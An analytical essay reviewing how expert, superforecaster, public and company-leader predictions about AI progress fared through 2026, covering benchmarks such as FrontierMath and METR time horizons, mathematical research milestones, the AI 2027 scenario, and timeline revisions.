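When LEAP's experts first forecast FrontierMath in the summer of 2025, the best score in Epoch AI's tests was 19%. The result at the end of that year was mildly surprising. It exceeded at least three-quarters of the experts' medians, but Murphy and colleagues report that the typical expert had given a score above 41.3% a one-in-four chance. Superforecasters' predictions were similar to the experts'. The public expected lower scores, with medians of 27% for 2025, 38% for 2027 and 50% for 2030.

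The 94% reached in September 2026 makes the experts' miss look bigger than it was, because Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark by then and the panel had been forecasting a harder test. The experts' median for the end of 2030 was 75%, and the typical 75th percentile was 93%. If a third of the original problems were impossible to answer correctly, 94% on the corrected version is equivalent to about 63% on the old one. That is above the median for the end of 2027, more than a year early, but below the median for 2030. On the same assumption, a model could not legitimately have reached the 2030 median on the original problems, because the maximum score would have been about 67%.

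In their written reasons, some panellists with high forecasts pointed to progress on MATH. One panellist wrote that the best score had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and thought FrontierMath could reach 70% to 80% or more by 2028. Those with low forecasts often said that the fastest progress was over, that good mathematical training data was scarce, or that companies had little reason to care. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math".

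LEAP's forecasts about programming proved too low almost immediately. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The experts' median was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd, a member of the panel, later gave 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

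A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than that combined total. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely but not absurd explanation. The question also concerns the best score by any model, which gives luck more chances to raise the result.

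Forecasts of METR's time horizon were also nearly overtaken within weeks. In the survey that began on 20 April 2026, the panel saw an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours as the current record. The medians for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The experts' median implies one doubling about every 216 days from the survey's launch, slower even than the 196-day trend since 2019. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October thought this was on track.

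The panel also estimated when a model would have an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the 80% horizon grows as METR's 50% horizon has, a model would reach eight hours in early 2027 on the long-run trend, or in September 2026 with an 89-day doubling time. The experts' median therefore implies a sharp slowdown, though METR's tasks may be too short to show clearly when a model passes eight hours.

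### Forecasts that were too high

Although some forecasters underestimated AI, *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public statements, found that most of the predictions it evaluated about 2025 overestimated how much AI would improve. Its sample came from people who chose to make notable predictions about the near future, and such people are more likely to expect dramatic progress. Organised surveys reduce this problem by putting the same questions to all participants, including people who would never have announced a prediction.

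The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In July 2026, a preliminary update by the AI Futures Project estimated measurable progress at about 75% of the predicted pace, up from its earlier estimate of 65%. Members of the group did well in the AI Digest survey, where Jonas Vollmer ranked 10th of 413 forecasters and Thomas Larsen 16th. But relative to other forecasters, Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. In each case, they had predicted too much progress.

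### Why some groups were closer than others

One way to compare the forecasts is to ask how much of the eventual gain people foresaw:

share of gain foreseen = (forecast − starting score) / (result − starting score)

The Hypermind forecasters predicted 13% of the first year's gain on MATH. LEAP's experts predicted 55% of the gain on FrontierMath in the second half of 2025. AI Digest's respondents predicted 57% of the gain on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld, 94% on RE-Bench and 98% on FrontierMath. They overestimated the gain on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 127% of it when measured from the score before o3.

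Part of the difference comes from how people used the trend. One LEAP panellist noted that FrontierMath scores had been rising by around five points every couple of months. Five more months at that pace would have taken the score from 19% to about 31%, almost exactly the experts' median for the end of 2025. Two further years would have taken it above 90%, but the median for 2027 was only 55%, so the typical expert expected progress to slow to about one point a month. Todd blamed a similar assumption for several forecasts that proved too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

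Knowing the field helped forecasters mainly when they knew the latest results. Experts did better than superforecasters on the XPT's AI questions. Three years later, the two groups gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath, after both had seen the same published scores and read the same background material. Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for MMLU beat Hypermind's partly because he had noticed that two recent methods could work together. General expertise was less reliable. Steinhardt had thought the first Hypermind forecasts for MATH were ambitious, and at least one person had told the group behind MATH that the new benchmark was pointless because models were so far from solving it.

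A wrong assumption about the pace of progress causes larger errors in longer forecasts. Suppose a score starts at 19% and its log-odds rise by 0.27 a month, roughly the rate on FrontierMath after allowing for the faulty problems. Someone who assumes half that rate will predict 29% after four months, when the true score is 41%, and 54% after a year, when the true score is 86%. This helps explain why one-year forecasts for 2025 did better than many of the longer ones. But even a short forecast is risky when a new model can appear at any time. The Hypermind forecasters were wrong about MATH within ten months, and LEAP's experts were wrong about LiveCodeBench Pro within weeks.

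Forecasters tend to overestimate scores near a ceiling, because they extend a fast rise into a range where few solvable questions remain. In log-odds, the 7-point overestimate on SWE-bench Verified was about as large as the 13-point underestimate on OSWorld, where scores were further from the ceiling. A forecaster who had checked a sample of the SWE-bench tasks for errors could have set a realistic maximum, then estimated how close the best model would get to it.

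## How forecasts of research ability fared

Forecasts of test scores were usually off by a number of points, but some forecasts of when AI would do original mathematics were decades too late. Yearly reviews of public predictions, however, tend to find that people expected too much from AI, so a forecaster who reads them needs to know which predictions each review includes.

### Famous open problems

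In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 wording as "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem", and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the different years' surveys as very similar, so any old and well-known problem would probably count, not only a Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946, arguably met that description in May 2026.

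Respondents in 2023 also expected AI to need 22 years before it could prove theorems that top journals would publish, but it took less than three. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the paper for acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. The same mathematician bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected. The bet looks good after the Navier–Stokes proof four months later, but "soon" and "many" are too vague to score.

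The experts on the LEAP panel gave a 20% chance in 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by the end of 2030, and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. These forecasts look very different from the researchers' 2054, but they cover different lengths of time. If the chance of a solution is the same every month, a forecast of probability P over T months implies that

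chance within the first t months = 1 − (1 − P)^(t/T)

Counting the forecasts from 2025 as made in August, this gives similar chances of a solution by September 2026:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied chance by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 50% by 2054 | 4% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 20% by the end of 2030 | 4% |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 | 3% |

Most forecasters probably expected the monthly chance to rise as models improved. That would lower all three figures, especially the researchers', because their forecast covers the longest period. All three groups thought a solution by September 2026 was very unlikely.

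Metaculus forecasters did well on one early deadline. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, the combined forecast of 73 people was a 1% chance that AI would solve one before July 2025, and it didn't.

Some people expected a solution too soon. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this prediction as false. A different OpenAI model solved one about eight months after the deadline. McLau's forecast has a worse Brier score for 2025 than a forecast of 1%, but someone who used it to plan for the next few years would have been much better prepared than someone who relied on the researchers' median.

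According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his July 2025 forecast that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, called the forecast "pure fantasy". A strict grader could say the progress came slightly late, because the Navier–Stokes proof took about 14 months, or could mark the forecast as right because of the unit-distance result. Marcus did better with another forecast, that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025.

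OpenAI's 2025 forecast of AI's research ability was too cautious. The company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

Tamay Besiroglu bet Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals* for $100,000 or less each. The odds were 3 to 1 in Besiroglu's favour, so he breaks even with a 25% chance of winning, and accepting the bet made sense for Litt only if he thought the chance was lower. The bet runs until 2030.

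### Predictions that came too early

Company leaders' predictions about work and general intelligence have a poor record so far. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines is the wrong measure. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and the review graded this mostly false.

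AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026, and only one, a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, had come true. The misses included Amodei's and Musk's predictions, Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five is a very small sample, and the site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions.

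Other predictions were early by only a few months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described reasonably compelling arguments that models would reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Models missed that date, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. METR's estimate passed eight hours in February 2026.

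A prediction can be impossible to grade if it doesn't specify a success rate. Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work on their own for eight hours by mid-2026. That was right at a 50% success rate, but at an 80% success rate, the time horizon in May was about three hours.

The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, has a longer record. It makes about ten predictions a year and grades them in the next edition. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions, so 48% were fully right, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report grades its own predictions, but it publishes a reason for each verdict.

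Getting 33 of 69 predictions right, a hit rate of 48%, would be excellent if each event had a one-in-ten chance of happening, but terrible if each was nearly certain. The report gives no probabilities, so nobody can check its calibration. In an analysis of the 59 predictions graded by July 2026, its predictions about products and company behaviour scored highest, at 75% with half credit, and those about investment and geopolitics scored lowest, at 38%. Its research predictions scored 63%.

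Many of the missed predictions were right in substance but too early. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It graded this as a miss, though the prediction came true later.

### Grading AI 2027

Most forecasters predict separate numbers or events. A scenario connects them, so readers can check whether the world is following the whole path and how quickly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might automate AI research during 2027 and become superhuman. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in February 2026.

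For each measurable prediction, the group compared the actual pace of change with the predicted one. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that leading companies would reach $500 billion in June, two months after its release. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after the release, so the actual pace was about a third of the predicted one.

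The forecasts varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as the group's model had implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as its published chart, which contained an error, had shown.

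When the group averaged these results over categories, it got a pace of 58% to 66% and settled on roughly 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gave higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the group considered this a worse measure.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. New data explain part of the increase, but the group had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had been among the scenario's worst. It now considered its biggest error to be its prediction about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, although it also doubted the survey it had chosen to measure this. The scenario had also described China merging its AI projects under government control by mid-2026, which did not happen, and the group did not think the leading companies'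 security had reached the predicted level.

The pace can be turned into a new forecast. The scenario has AI automating all coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. If everything moves at the same fraction of the predicted speed, then

months from publication = 21 / pace

A pace of 65% gives December 2027, 75% gives August 2027 and 90% gives March 2027. The calculation assumes the same pace for everything, including unprecedented events. Up to 2026, the scenario mostly continues existing trends. After that, it depends on AI speeding up AI research, so a good record on revenue and benchmarks only weakly supports the most dramatic part.

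The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. The group's own estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was only 17% of what it had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that revenue, which does reflect real use, had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

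Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast. If that was accurate, reality had about an 80% chance of being slower, so a pace below 100% of the scenario's does not show that the writers expected too much.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". He began with the situation in 2021, wrote the most plausible next year he could, and then continued from there. He later graded the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

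The essay did well on the direction of the technology. It predicted that in 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer, in "bureaucracies" where several copies check and build on one another's work. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem by passing messages were an extreme case of this. The essay also predicted that AI assistants would become common in 2026, without a visible effect on economic growth.

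Kokotajlo's forecast did worse on society and hardware. He expected much more AI propaganda than there seems to have been, and expected political groups to split into separate online worlds. He also thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024. He was partly right that agents would come from combining language models with methods from game-playing AI, but he expected developers to train them on games such as *Diplomacy*, and they instead used mathematics, programming and web research.

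Kokotajlo said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years and that some predictions were too vague to grade properly. One successful scenario can't establish that the method works, because many people write scenarios and readers remember the ones that came true. But the essay is good evidence that someone who asked what developers would obviously try next could have foreseen research by teams of agents five years ahead.

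### Why the reviews disagree

Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The other reviews seem to contradict this because they cover different predictions.

| Review | What it covers | Result |
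|---|---|---|
| *2025 in AI predictions* | Notable public statements about 2025 | Mostly too high |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The loudest public predictions | 1 of 5 came true |
| State of AI Report | Its own predictions of specific events | 33 of 69 fully right |
| AI Futures Project | Its own fast scenario | 70% to 90% of the predicted pace |
| Todd | Surveys, a forecasting panel, company leaders and Todd's own forecasts | Almost all too low |

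Reviews of predictions about a single year include too few of the forecasts that put an event too late. Suppose ten people each name a different year, from 2025 to 2034, for an event that happens in 2028. A reviewer at the end of 2027 can grade only the three whose dates have passed, all of which were too early. A reviewer who grades all ten after the event finds three too early, one right and six too late. Similarly, a researcher's forecast of 2054 would not appear in a review of predictions about 2025, but it was shown to be clearly wrong in September 2026.

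The dates of the reviews also matter, because *2025 in AI predictions* came out before the Navier–Stokes proof and the other mathematical results of 2026, while Todd wrote after them.

The reviews also differ in their mix of predictions about abilities and predictions about economic effects. Predictions about test scores and mathematics were mostly too low, while predictions that AI would replace workers were mostly too high. One commentator expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months of 2025. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

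People bought and used AI faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. However, employers did not replace workers as fast as some company leaders had suggested.

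Many of the forecasts in Todd's sample came from one panel in 2025, so a single error about the pace of progress could have made most of them too low. Three of Todd's own formal forecasts were within the stated range and two were much too low, but five forecasts are too few to establish bad calibration. Todd thought one revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026, might turn out too high.

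Todd also suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it to take six to 18. This correction is useful over short periods, but it multiplies the wait by one to three. A two-year forecast would become two to six years, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about when AI will automate research.

### The revisions of November 2026

In August, Kokotajlo and several colleagues had published new forecasts of when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives median dates of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland's range was especially wide, with a 10% chance of a date before June 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070.

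One of their methods extends the speed-up, or uplift, that AI gives to programmers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the method assumes that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Here d is the doubling time in months, U is the current uplift and U* is the uplift at which AI could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median values were d = 5, U = 2 and U* = 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which ends in May 2028. The date depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody has measured well. An uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would give September 2027, while 1.3 would give early 2029.

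Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

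Their main new evidence was METR's report on Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On Anthropic's internal index, that meant about 29 points a year instead of 15. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, as METR guessed, the speed-up due to AI is

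1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Even the fastest version of the group's August model assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, AI's speed-up of research is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, though in February it had lagged further behind the scenario than any other quantity. AI may really have begun to help much more, but the earlier and later estimates also came from different kinds of evidence, and neither is precise.

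Lifland and colleagues checked the forecast with several simple extrapolations, which put the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 times in November, and a later date when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

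Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then came to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. By one model, doubling the growth of that computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

Tadepalli also found the reported benefits to staff implausible. In informal polls at Anthropic, the reported speed-up reached 12-fold in October. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would be better off losing 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI's researchers gave more modest answers when asked about such a trade. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up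 of about 1.3-fold, though the estimate excludes any benefit GPT-5.2 already gave.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from ECI scores put the 80% time horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work, which was therefore about 12 minutes. METR's measured figure in May was lower than the extrapolation, at about three hours, or roughly 15 times OpenAI's. Critics of Naam's comparison pointed out that some of the tasks inside a company may be impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. The comparison is still a good reason not to assume that a company can hand a model research projects as long as its time horizon on a benchmark.

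### Why one group says 2027 and another 2050

In spring 2026 the LEAP panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters.

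The 2050 date is therefore conditional on AGI arriving this century. On that condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives this century gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, which reaches 50% only in about 2057. These overall figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between LEAP's forecasts and those of Lifland and colleagues. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at AI research, while LEAP's AGI must also do the work of lawyers, accountants and managers. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in secret, but LEAP requires a product on the market and agreement among panellists, which could add years.

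Yet differences in definition can't explain most of the gap. Lifland and colleagues gave AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That requires at least as much ability as LEAP's definition of AGI, but LEAP's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

New evidence explains some of the remaining gap, since the panel answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report on Anthropic. But the two groups already disagreed when they had much the same public evidence. In February Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years after that. These dates were about 15 to 20 years earlier than the panel's 2050. By November the two had made their forecasts earlier by perhaps two to six years, so most of the gap predates the new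 evidence.

The panel also revises its views slowly. It forecast AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity. Experts who answered both times raised their forecast from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

The main disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect such systems to become expert at nearly everything else soon afterwards. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slower progress usually doubt this, because many fields lack good data and collecting it takes time. METR's report concerns only how fast AI speeds up AI research, so it has little bearing on that doubt. Someone could accept that AI will replace the best AI researchers in 2027 and still expect AGI, as LEAP defines it, to arrive much later.
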